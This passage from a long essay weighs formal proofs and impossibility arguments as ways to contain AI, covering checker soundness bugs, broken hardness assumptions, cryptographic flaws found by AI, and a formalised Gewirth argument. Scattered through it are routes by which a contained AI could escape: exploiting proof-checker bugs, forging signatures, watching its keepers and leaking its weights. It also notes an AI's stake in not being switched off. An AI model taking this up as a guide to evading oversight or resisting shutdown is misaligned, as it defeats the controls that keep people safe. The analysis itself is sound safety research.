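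The bug with repeated requests shows how a specification can be too weak. The server ignored duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched that feature off by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. If the network delivered a £40 request twice, the payment agent described earlier could pay £80 without breaking its limit of £50 per payment or £200 per day.

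The faulty tool was more alarming because it could accept any program, even an obviously wrong one. The verifier printed one message with its results and a second if the search for a proof had crashed, but the tool stopped reading after the first. Running out of memory could trigger the bug.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend in 2026 attacking the verified version of zlib, the compression library that AI had rewritten in Lean. It reports about 105 million test runs with no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file caused a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The agent also crashed the library's archive-file reader, which had no proofs. Lean (2026) lists a fix for the runtime bug in a release dated 14 April.

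An AI trying to get past a proved barrier would probably look for bugs at the boundary between proved and unproved code, but testers can look there first. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that concentrated on this boundary, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

### Modelling the world

The missing size limit in CompCert was an error in a model of a processor, a device that people designed and documented. Some critics doubt that anyone can model the rest of the world well enough for safety proofs. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about physical systems are at best about rough approximations of them, and that most of the AI threats people worry about are too complex for even approximate proofs to provide meaningful guarantees.

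The pipe from the discussion of world models shows how a cautious model can fail. The pipe bursts above 10 bar, and the model allows for pressures up to 9 bar when the pump runs at full speed. Now suppose somebody shuts a valve suddenly while water is flowing at one metre a second. Stopping the water sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, an effect plumbers call water hammer. The rise in pressure is roughly the density of water times the speed of the wave times the change in the water's speed:

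1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1,200,000 pascals, or 12 bar.

The pipe bursts, although the proof about the model is still valid. The model left out the cause, water hammer, so allowing for larger measurement errors wouldn't have fixed it. Engineers know about this effect and would include it, but nobody has a complete list of the equivalent effects in a human body, let alone in a society.

Researchers who favour guaranteed safety have several replies. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a cautious model, not a perfect one. People who rely on tests or expert judgement also have a model of the world, usually an unwritten one, and mistakes are easier to find in a written model. Operators can compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when the two disagree. This is sensible, but the backup has to act in time without making things worse. A backup that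 responded to high pressure by slamming a valve shut would cause more water hammer.

The critics are most persuasive when a guarantee depends on describing much of the world correctly. Guaranteeing the limit on payments requires little more than a correct description of the software and its connection to the bank, so the critics' doubts count far less against it than against Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine.

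### How often mathematicians are wrong

Even a perfect model would be of little use if the proof about it were wrong. Kornai documents three serious errors in mathematics and physics: Kempe's map proof, a physics calculation from 1939, and a later calculation of the electron's magnetism in which two of 47 integrals needed correcting. He assumes that scientists have published at most three million papers in these fields, so he puts the error rate at one per million or higher.

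Kornai's minimum counts only the three errors he chose to mention, so the true rate is surely much higher. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate whose low end, 0.1% of papers, is a thousand times that minimum. Both rates are too high for an average paper to be trusted at the level of 10⁻⁶⁴.

Kornai therefore wants short, simple proofs. He imagines a superior intelligence that knows whether a theorem's proof is right and offers a bet to people who believe the proof. They enter a room and push a button. If the proof is right, each gets $100, and if it is wrong, they all die. Kornai expects few people to take the bet on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took about 100 mathematicians and 20,000 pages. But he thinks most people who know the proof of the first Sylow theorem would see the bet as an easy way to make $100.

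In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The first Sylow theorem states that if a power of a prime number divides the size of a finite group, the group contains a group with that many elements. Since 8 is a power of 2 and divides 24, some set of eight of the cube's rotations forms a group. Kornai compares the computer-checked proof of this theorem with that of the odd-order theorem, a much harder result about groups with an odd number of elements. Both proofs use the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

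| | First Sylow theorem | Odd-order theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 350 | about 170,000 |
| Definitions | 15 | about 15,000 |
| Theorems | 90 | about 4,200 |
| Work | 2 people for 2 weeks | 15 people for 6 years, many part-time |

If people checked these proofs by eye and missed a mistake in one line per million, the short proof would have a 0.035% chance of containing a mistake and the long proof about 16%. Length matters much less when a computer checks every line. A person then has to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, which are fairly short even for the odd-order theorem. So Kornai needs a short, clear statement more than a short proof, but the terms in his moral principle, "freedom" and "well-being", are much harder to define than a mathematical group.

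When Kornai wrote, nobody had produced a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic has since produced one in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It is about 76 times as long as the odd-order proof. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would want to read a proof like this, so confidence in it depends on the program that checked it.

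### When the checker accepts a falsehood

Lean and Rocq each have a kernel, a fairly small program that checks every step of a proof. Mistakes in the rest of the software do little harm, because the kernel should reject any bad proof that results. But if the kernel accepts a proof of even one contradiction, such as 0 = 1, it can be made to accept anything, since in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A dishonest producer could then get the pump owner's computer to accept a proof that 150 is at most 100.

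Kernels used to have a very good record. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found such a bug, known as a soundness bug, in Lean 3's kernel in its entire release history. In 2026, people began to find soundness bugs in newer software with the help of AI. In March, people working with AI found seven proofs of falsehood that Rocq's kernel accepted. On 22 July, Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

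Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

The disproof was wrong, as Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of an obviously false statement and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within about an hour, and the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

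The kernel had failed to check certain parts of a definition. Nanoda did check them, but an older version had an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both flaws by placing an expression that this version wrongly accepted in the part that the kernel skipped. According to the postmortem, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

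An ordinary Lean proof couldn't have triggered the kernel bug by accident, because triggering it took a program running inside Lean that sent a definition directly to the kernel. This offers little protection for proof-carrying code, where the producer may be dishonest and could trigger the bug deliberately. The bug also got past the procedure that Lean's developers recommended for checking possibly dishonest proofs. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) demonstrated a proof of 0 = 1 and warned that anyone using Lean for safety certification should recheck existing proofs. He quotes de Moura's comment on the bug: "This is going to keep happening." The next major release, on 10 August, fixed three more soundness bugs, according to Lean.

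An AI can help to produce a false "proof" that a real checker accepts, even though Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a falsehood. Someone relying on that checker to decide whether to open a lock would be misled just as if the AI had proved the falsehood.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It used a shortcut in Lean that settles some questions by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step, so the kernel wasn't at fault this time. For a piece of text starting at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results proved that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one. Listing the proof's axioms would have shown that it relied on the compiler. The developers fixed the memory problem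 behind the bug within about three hours and the remaining disagreement five days later.

### Several checkers

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, refused to gloat over the false disproof in Lean. In his Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he pointed out that people had also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

One remedy is to run several checkers and accept a proof only if all of them accept it. Lean's developers host a collection of independently written kernels for this purpose, and they note that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The July bug shows why the checkers need to be truly independent. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

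Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. In tests of the 11 compilers, however, no two unrelated compilers produced the same wrong result. Proof checkers may be more like the compilers, but an AI could deliberately search for a proof that all of them wrongly accept. This should be harder than breaking through barriers one at a time, because a single proof has to exploit a flaw in every checker, as the July disproof did with two.

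In one of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson asked who would verify the verifier, and who would verify the verifier's verifier. In practice, people can stop when they reach a program that is short enough to read, such as the 300-line Metamath checker. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described works well at that scale, because mathematicians and programmers can argue over a few hundred lines and a specification, even if none of them will read 13 million lines of proof. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) also accept that proof is a social activity and argue that formal verification should make the collaboration easier.

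Keepers can also take their time checking a proof, which they can't do when watching a running system. They can check it with several up-to-date checkers before they let the AI's code run, and again when new versions of the checkers come out. The nanoda checker accepted the false Collatz disproof only because the copy used was a week out of date.

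## Goals that no system can reach, however capable

No AI system can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its code or goals. Kornai hopes to rule out harmful goals with the same certainty.

However, few harmful goals are impossible in this way. Many other goals look impossible only because the methods people have tried are too slow, and in 2026 AI systems found faster methods for several of them.

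### A thousand books

In Kornai's library example, the owner of 1,000 books wants to keep the best 500, and a computer will compare every possible selection at a billion a second. The exact number of selections is 1000!/(500! × 500!), which is tedious to work out, but a rough minimum is easy:

1. The owner either keeps or discards each book, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections of all sizes.
2. A selection can have any of 1,001 sizes, from no books to all of them.
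3. More selections contain 500 books than any other number, so at least 1/1,001 of all selections contain 500.

The number of selections is therefore at least

2¹⁰⁰⁰ / 1,001 ≈ 10²⁹⁸,

and the search will take over 10²⁸⁹ seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The exact number of selections is about 25 times larger than this minimum, but the owner doesn't need it to see that the plan is hopeless.

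The method of bounds gives up precision to gain reliability. A three-line estimate leaves much less room for error than a long exact calculation, which often goes wrong. Kornai mentions William Shanks, who calculated π to 707 places in 1873 and got only the first 527 right.

A better computer wouldn't make the plan feasible. Lloyd estimated that the whole universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Even at one operation per selection, the owner would need about 10¹⁷⁸ universes.

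Applied to AI, the method would spare people from having to predict what a system will do. They would only have to show that certain outcomes are beyond it. How certain they can be depends on what stands in the way:

| Obstacle | Example of a goal | What could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Square the circle with ruler and compass | Nothing, if the proof is right |
| Physical law | Get a message to Mars in one second | A mistake in physics |
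| Chaos | Forecast the rain on one afternoon next year | Impossibly precise measurements |
| Slow methods | Forge a digital signature | A faster method |

### What logic forbids

Squaring a circle means using a ruler and compass to draw a square with the same area. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that can be calculated by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots a finite number of times. Every such length solves an equation built from whole numbers and powers of x, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no equation of this kind. Anyone who could draw √π with these tools could also draw π, so nobody can square the circle.

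The theorem rules out only an exact construction with those two tools. The fraction 355/113 is within one part in ten million of π, and a ruler and compass can produce a square with that area. Someone who rolls a wheel half a turn along the ground marks off exactly π times its radius, and can then construct the square with ruler and compass. If the goal were harmful, an approximate result, or an exact one reached with a different tool, might be just as bad.

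Kornai's other example is a group with 63 × 10²³ elements that contains no group of 9 elements. To see why the first Sylow theorem applies, split the number into primes:

63 × 10²³ = 3² × 7 × 2²³ × 5²³.

The theorem guarantees a subgroup with 9 elements because 9 is a power of the prime number 3 and divides the number of elements in the group. The guarantee covers only prime powers. For example, the 12 rotations of a regular tetrahedron contain no subgroup of six, although 6 divides 12.

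The proof doesn't require knowing how the group's elements combine. The number of ways to pick 9 elements from the group is not a multiple of 3. Multiplying all 9 elements of a set by the same group element gives another set of 9, and sets that can be turned into each other this way form a family. Because the total number of sets is not a multiple of 3, at least one family must have a size that is not a multiple of 3.

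For any set in that family, the elements that leave it unchanged form a subgroup, and the subgroup's size times the family's size equals 63 × 10²³. The family's size isn't divisible by 3, so the subgroup's size is a multiple of 9. The subgroup also can't have more than 9 elements, because each one sends a given member of the set to a different one of the set's 9 members. So it has exactly 9 elements.

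A superintelligence could know far more about groups than any mathematician and still not build one that escapes this argument.

### What physics forbids

Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, and no signal travels faster. An AI on Earth therefore can't steer a robot on Mars around a rock that the robot will hit in two seconds. But it could send a steering program in advance, so that the robot can avoid the rock without remote control.

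Claims about physical limits also depend on the physics being right. Kornai argues that new theories will still agree with existing measurements. Mercury's orbit was the most glaring failure of Newton's physics, yet the discrepancy takes over a million years to add up to one extra turn. This is a good reason to trust predictions about familiar situations, but new physics can change what is possible in unfamiliar ones. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was almost certain that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 500 million years, because no known source of energy could have lasted that long. He did allow for an unknown source, which turned out to be nuclear fusion. It has powered the Sun for about 4.6 billion years.

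Chaos limits forecasting in a different way, because small errors in a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow until they make the forecast useless. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 10 degrees. If the measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes about 13 days. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days. To forecast the temperature a year ahead, forecasters would have to measure today's temperature to within about 10⁻⁵⁴ of a degree.

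The doubling time is only illustrative, but in general each extra digit of precision adds the same small amount of time to the forecast. Even an enormous advantage in intelligence and instruments therefore doesn't extend it very far.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can often reach its goal without a long forecast. A driver can't predict every gust of wind but still arrives by correcting the steering along the way. Chaos can even help, since a small push at the right moment has large effects. In the 1980s NASA used this to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. An AI trying to escape could likewise watch its keepers and adjust its plan.

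### A slow method is not an impossible goal

The calculation about the library shows that nobody can check every selection. It doesn't show that nobody can find the best one.

Suppose each book has a score, and a selection is worth the sum of its books' scores. The owner can sort the books by score and keep the top 500. If a selection leaves out a book that scores higher than one it includes, swapping the two improves it, so no selection beats the top 500. Sorting 1,000 books takes about 10,000 comparisons, or a hundred-thousandth of a second on the computer that needed 10²⁸⁹ seconds.

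At the other extreme, the scores of different selections might be unrelated. An ordinary computer would then have to check essentially all of them to be sure of finding the best. A quantum computer could do it in roughly the square root of that number of steps, but this is still more than 10¹⁴⁹, far beyond Lloyd's limit, so the limit rules out the goal itself as well as the method of checking every selection.

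Most interesting problems lie between these extremes. The owner might have a list of rules, each with three ways to satisfy it, such as "keep the atlas, keep the dictionary or throw out the encyclopaedia", and want to know whether any selection satisfies every rule. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT.

Trying every selection of 1,000 books would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. But the best general algorithms known by the summer of 2026 needed about 1.307ⁿ steps for n books, ignoring smaller factors. For 1,000 books that is about 10¹¹⁶ steps, which is far too many to carry out in practice but just below Lloyd's limit for the universe.

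Nobody knows how much algorithms could improve. This question is closely related to the P versus NP problem. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Aaronson describes that problem informally as asking whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best possible method. Experts have repeatedly been too quick to answer yes. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) describes how a mathematician named Yablonski wrongly claimed to have proved that brute force was unavoidable, and how researchers later found faster algorithms for many classic problems. When a recent article claimed to prove that such problems need exhaustive search, Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

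A correct proof may cover only some methods. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) explains that the proof covers circuits that do arithmetic on whole numbers or other quantities. It doesn't cover circuits that work directly on bits, as real computers do, so a faster method of that kind remains possible.

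### Assumptions that fell in 2026

When computer scientists can't prove that a problem is hard, they often assume it is and work out what follows. This is called a hardness assumption. It offers much weaker protection than a theorem because it could be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely believed assumption that, for some c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If it is true, each extra book in the library would multiply the work by at least some fixed factor.

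The evidence was mostly that many clever people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both versions. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's algorithm needs about

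2^(C · n log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the factor for each extra book eventually shrinks towards 1.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (books and rules, in the library). That number has over 39,000 digits, so no real library will benefit.

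Many other results depended on the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that these results have lost their support but may still be true. The new algorithm does not help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and P versus NP remains open.

Two more assumptions were disproved at around the same time, according to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n¹·⁹⁹⁹², which for a list of a million numbers would save roughly 1% of the work if nothing else changed. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. An assumption that people have long believed without proof can be right, as it was when they believed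 that trisecting an angle with ruler and compass was impossible in general, but it can't support a guarantee until it is proved.

### Locks that rest on assumptions

Digital signatures are more relevant to AI containment than 3-SAT, because Tegmark and Omohundro need them for many of their proposed devices. The issuer of a permission token signs it with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public one. In principle, anyone with the public key and unlimited time can work out how to forge signatures, so the scheme is safe only if doing so takes too long to be practical.

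The chance of guessing a lock's random 256-bit key depends only on the number of possible keys and the number of guesses allowed, so no clever algorithm can improve it. The security of a signature scheme requires the extra assumption that nobody will find a shortcut for forging signatures.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed that the company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in the algorithm itself. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that years of expert review had missed the flaw.

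HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, was completely broken. A 96-core server recovered its key in 3 hours and 42 minutes, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The full-strength HAWK-512 was not broken in practice. Its designers had intended an attack to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, but Aumasson's *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) puts the new figure at 2¹⁰⁸ at most. That is about a million times less work, though still far too much for anyone to carry out. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition anyway, according to the French news report *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

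No working product used HAWK, but a keeper who had chosen it to contain an AI would have been relying on an assumption that an AI could overturn in less than three days. The same project's results for AES, a widely used cipher, are mildly encouraging. The model sped up an attack on a weakened version, but Aumasson thinks its failure to find an attack on the full version may matter more.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that several new encryption standards rely on. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. If n is the size of each structured part and the number of parts stays fixed, the computation required grows roughly like n^(log n), much more slowly than experts had expected.

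The algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two US standards in the same family. Attacking even their smallest versions with it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to a panel of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need much less computation and are still far out of reach. The standards increase security by adding more parts while keeping n at 256. Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), notes that the computation needed for the new attack grows exponentially with the number of parts.

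Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because hurried changes are more likely to cause a leak.

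The results reduced confidence that the extra structure is harmless. The attack would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is far beyond Lloyd's limit, but like the library figure, this number applies to only one method, and CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. This is also good advice for containment, provided that the keepers learn about the break before the AI uses it.

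### Failing can still do harm

A theorem guarantees that a system won't reach an impossible goal, but the system might still try. Kornai says that AGIs "can mess with finite groups all they want" without building one that violates Sylow's theorem. The attempt is harmless if it stays on paper, but it might not be if the system took over a power station to run more calculations.

Pursuing a goal can do harm even when the goal is impossible to reach. Several emperors of China's Tang dynasty probably died from drinking elixirs, some containing mercury, that were supposed to make them immortal.

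An intelligent system that read Lindemann's proof might or might not give up trying to square the circle, depending on its goal. If it values only squaring the circle, even a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the proof is wrong gives it a reason to keep trying, because nothing else has any value to it. If its goal is to get as close as possible, it can always improve on its last attempt, so it would always lose something by being switched off.

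Kornai rightly remarks that degrees of belief are irrelevant to Sylow's theorem, since a group has its subgroups whatever anyone thinks. But a system's beliefs about what it can achieve affect what it does in pursuit of a goal, even an impossible one, so they matter a great deal to people nearby.

The larger problem is that most of the goals people fear are physically possible. Smallpox, for example, killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Kornai derives his target of one error in 10⁶⁴ operations from past mass extinctions, which show that the outcome he wants to prevent is possible. Killing everyone would also take far fewer than 10¹²⁰ operations.

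Operators can sometimes make a harmful goal impossible by changing the system's surroundings. Suppose a system's weights fill 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹¹ bits, and are incompressible. If its only channel to the outside carries one yes-or-no answer a second, sending out a full copy would take about 25,000 years. A more intelligent system could not send the copy any faster, because k yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2ᵏ messages.

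The bound holds only if the system has no other channel, so the keepers still need a reliable box, which Kornai hoped to do without. It also limits only how much the system can send, so a short message could still do harm. For example, a false "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe could kill people. To exclude such harm by pure deduction, Kornai needs an argument that the harm itself is forbidden, and he looks for one in moral philosophy.

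## Whether reason alone rules out harmful goals

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts herself unless she accepts that everyone else who does so has rights to freedom and well-being. Kornai hopes to turn this argument into a theorem, which would mean that an AI that reasoned well enough could not consistently adopt a goal such as killing everyone.

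A computer has checked a version of the argument, but only after two researchers added premises, including one that supplies the step Gewirth's critics dispute. Even a flawless proof would show only that a harmful AI was inconsistent, which might not stop it, since people often act inconsistently.

### A burglar claims her rights

Gewirth wanted to convince people who start with no moral beliefs, so a burglar is a good test. Suppose Agnes has set out to steal Brian's silver. Gewirth's best-known defender, Deryck Beyleveld, in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), numbered the steps of the argument, and Kornai lists the main ones:

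| Step | What the agent must accept | In Agnes's case |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | I act voluntarily for a purpose | She has chosen to steal the silver |
| (2) | My purpose is good | She thinks the silver is worth having, whatever she thinks of burglary |
| (3) | I need freedom and well-being to act at all | Locked up or starving, she could do very little |
| (4) | My freedom and well-being are necessary goods | Whatever she wants, she has to want these too |
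| (5) | I have a right to them, even if nobody else does | Other people ought not to take them from her |
| (9) | Other agents have a right to theirs | Brian ought to keep his |
| (13) | Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being | So she ought to leave the silver alone |

Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. Well-being is broader and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, includes first life, health and food, then not being robbed or lied to, and finally things that make people more capable, such as education and self-esteem.

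To get from step (5) to step (9), Gewirth asks why Agnes thinks she has the right. If she says it is because she is unusually clever, she has to admit that she would have no right if she were less clever. But steps (1) to (5) relied only on her acting for purposes, so that must be enough to give her the right. Brian acts for purposes too, so he also has it. The result is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of the people she affects as well as her own.

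As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Gewirth's conclusion is strictly about what rational agents must believe. He argues that Agnes must accept that Brian has rights, which is not quite the same as proving that Brian has them.

### Removing one corner of the orthogonality thesis

Kornai thinks any AGI would meet the argument's starting conditions, because it would act for purposes and reason about the consequences. The conclusion would then apply whatever the system's goals were.

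Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows almost any level of intelligence to go with almost any final goal. Kornai would rule out only systems that are intelligent enough to follow Gewirth's argument and have goals that violate its principle. Less intelligent systems could still have terrible goals, and highly intelligent ones could still have playing chess as their only goal. He is looking for something like the doctor's rule of first doing no harm, rather than a complete ethics.

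Other critics of the thesis rely on evidence about how minds develop. Their usual target is Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the Earth into them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the story as highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what they learn depends on what they need. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI on decisions from science fiction, suggests that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. Thorstad discusses simple agents that learned to collect keys when they should have been opening chests, and observes that any current language model could explain the mistake.

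All this makes a literal-minded paperclip maker less likely, but the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A system can understand a moral rule without caring about it, just as a burglar could probably explain why burglary is wrong. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis as claiming that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis and treats the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing as something designers must provide separately.

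Kornai's theorem would be a stronger objection than any of this evidence, because it would make one combination irrational instead of merely unusual.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also tries to derive ethics from consistency, but with a shorter argument. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want one and can get away with it. If everybody with those reasons stole watches, the shop would install better security and I couldn't get away with it. My reasons therefore conflict with the assumption that everyone who shares them acts as I do. This argument works against shoplifting, but a superintelligence might have reasons that apply to nobody else, for example that it alone can defeat every security system. Gewirth's argument avoids this problem because it relies only on needs that all agents share.

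### The argument in a proof assistant

Kornai called for a formal proof in 2014. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller supplied one in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), using Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. They added a stronger version in April 2019.

Their proof combines three logics. The framework is Isabelle's higher-order logic, which can make statements about all properties as well as all individuals. Within it they built a logic of obligation designed by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. This logic handles pairs of duties such as "don't break the window" and "if you do break it, pay for it", which lead to paradoxes in simpler logics of obligation.

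The third logic, from the philosopher David Kaplan, deals with words such as "I". The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use truth of this kind for claims that every agent must accept from her own point of view. This kind of truth is weaker than the ordinary logical necessity Kornai had hoped for.

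A standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second, according to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*. To make it work, however, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated:

- **Goodness.** If something is good for an agent by definition, it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
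- **Ought implies ought to can.** If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- **Interference.** Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it can't come about.
- **Agency.** Anyone who is an agent is an agent from everybody's point of view.

The first three take Agnes from needing her freedom to having a right to it:

1. Her freedom and well-being are good for her by definition, since she needs them for any purpose.
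2. By the goodness premise, she ought to have them.
3. By the second premise, it ought to be possible for her to have them.
4. By the interference premise, that means nobody ought to interfere with them.
5. This is how the proof defines a right.

A proof checker establishes only that an argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. The argument is sound only if the premises are also true. "Whatever Agnes needs belongs to her, and she needs the silver, so the silver belongs to her" is valid but unsound, because needing something does not make it hers.

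The goodness premise matters most here because it takes the proof from what Agnes wants and needs to what ought to happen. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as the intuitive idea of seeking the good, and as the weakest premise they had found that made the proof work. They mean it to express a practical obligation, such as that Agnes ought to protect her own freedom if she wants to get anything done. But a formula in this logic can't specify who has the obligation, so "Agnes ought to protect her freedom" and "other people ought to leave Agnes free" both start from the same statement, that her freedom ought to be the case. Many people, including Gewirth's critics, would accept the first obligation and reject the second.

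### A premise that proves too much

The goodness premise also has a technical fault. It asserts, for every possible X, that X ought to be the case, given that X is good for Agnes by definition. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "X ought to be the case, given Y" can be true only if X and Y can be true together. Whatever is good for Agnes by definition is good for her in every situation. If X is not good for her in some situation, the condition "X is good for Agnes by definition" can never be met, so the premise's assertion about X is false.

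So the premise as written can be true only if every possible state of affairs is good for Agnes by definition, including the loss of her freedom. Every possible state of affairs then ought to be the case. The same premises prove both that nobody ought to interfere with her freedom and well-being and that somebody ought to. Isabelle finds no contradiction because this logic allows conflicting obligations. One step of the published proof relies on this fault, since it infers that something is good for the agent from the goodness premise and the mere possibility of freedom and well-being.

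This looks easy to repair. The premise could begin "if X is possible and good for Agnes by definition", and the rest of the proof still seems to work without producing the unwanted conclusion. The repair wouldn't satisfy the critics, who also object to the intended premise. Even if the fault can be repaired, it is a warning for Kornai's programme, because the checker correctly approved every line of a proof whose main premise didn't mean what its authors intended.

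The interference premise is also too strong. If a landslide traps Agnes in her house, so that she can't be free, the premise implies that some individual is interfering with her. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version but could neither prove nor refute the argument with it.

They also used a program to check that the premises don't contradict one another. The program found an imaginary world in which all the premises hold. It has only one individual and two possible situations, one with freedom and well-being and one without. Later they added two agents, X and Y, and showed that Y has to respect X's rights. The consistency check for this part also used one individual, so X and Y were the same person. This rules out a contradiction, but it is a poor test of a principle about how to treat other people.

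They wanted to show that computers can handle a complicated ethical theory, and they say they are not defending Gewirth's. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) similarly uses the proof as one case study in a wider framework for ethical and legal reasoning by machines.

### The amoralist

Agnes can stop at step (4). She might say that she needs her freedom and will fight for it, without claiming that anybody has a duty to respect it. Philosophers call someone who takes this position an amoralist.

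Gewirth replies that she is contradicting herself. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, lays out the reasoning. If other people have no duty to leave her freedom alone, they may take it away, so it is permissible for her not to have it. But she has already accepted that she must have it.

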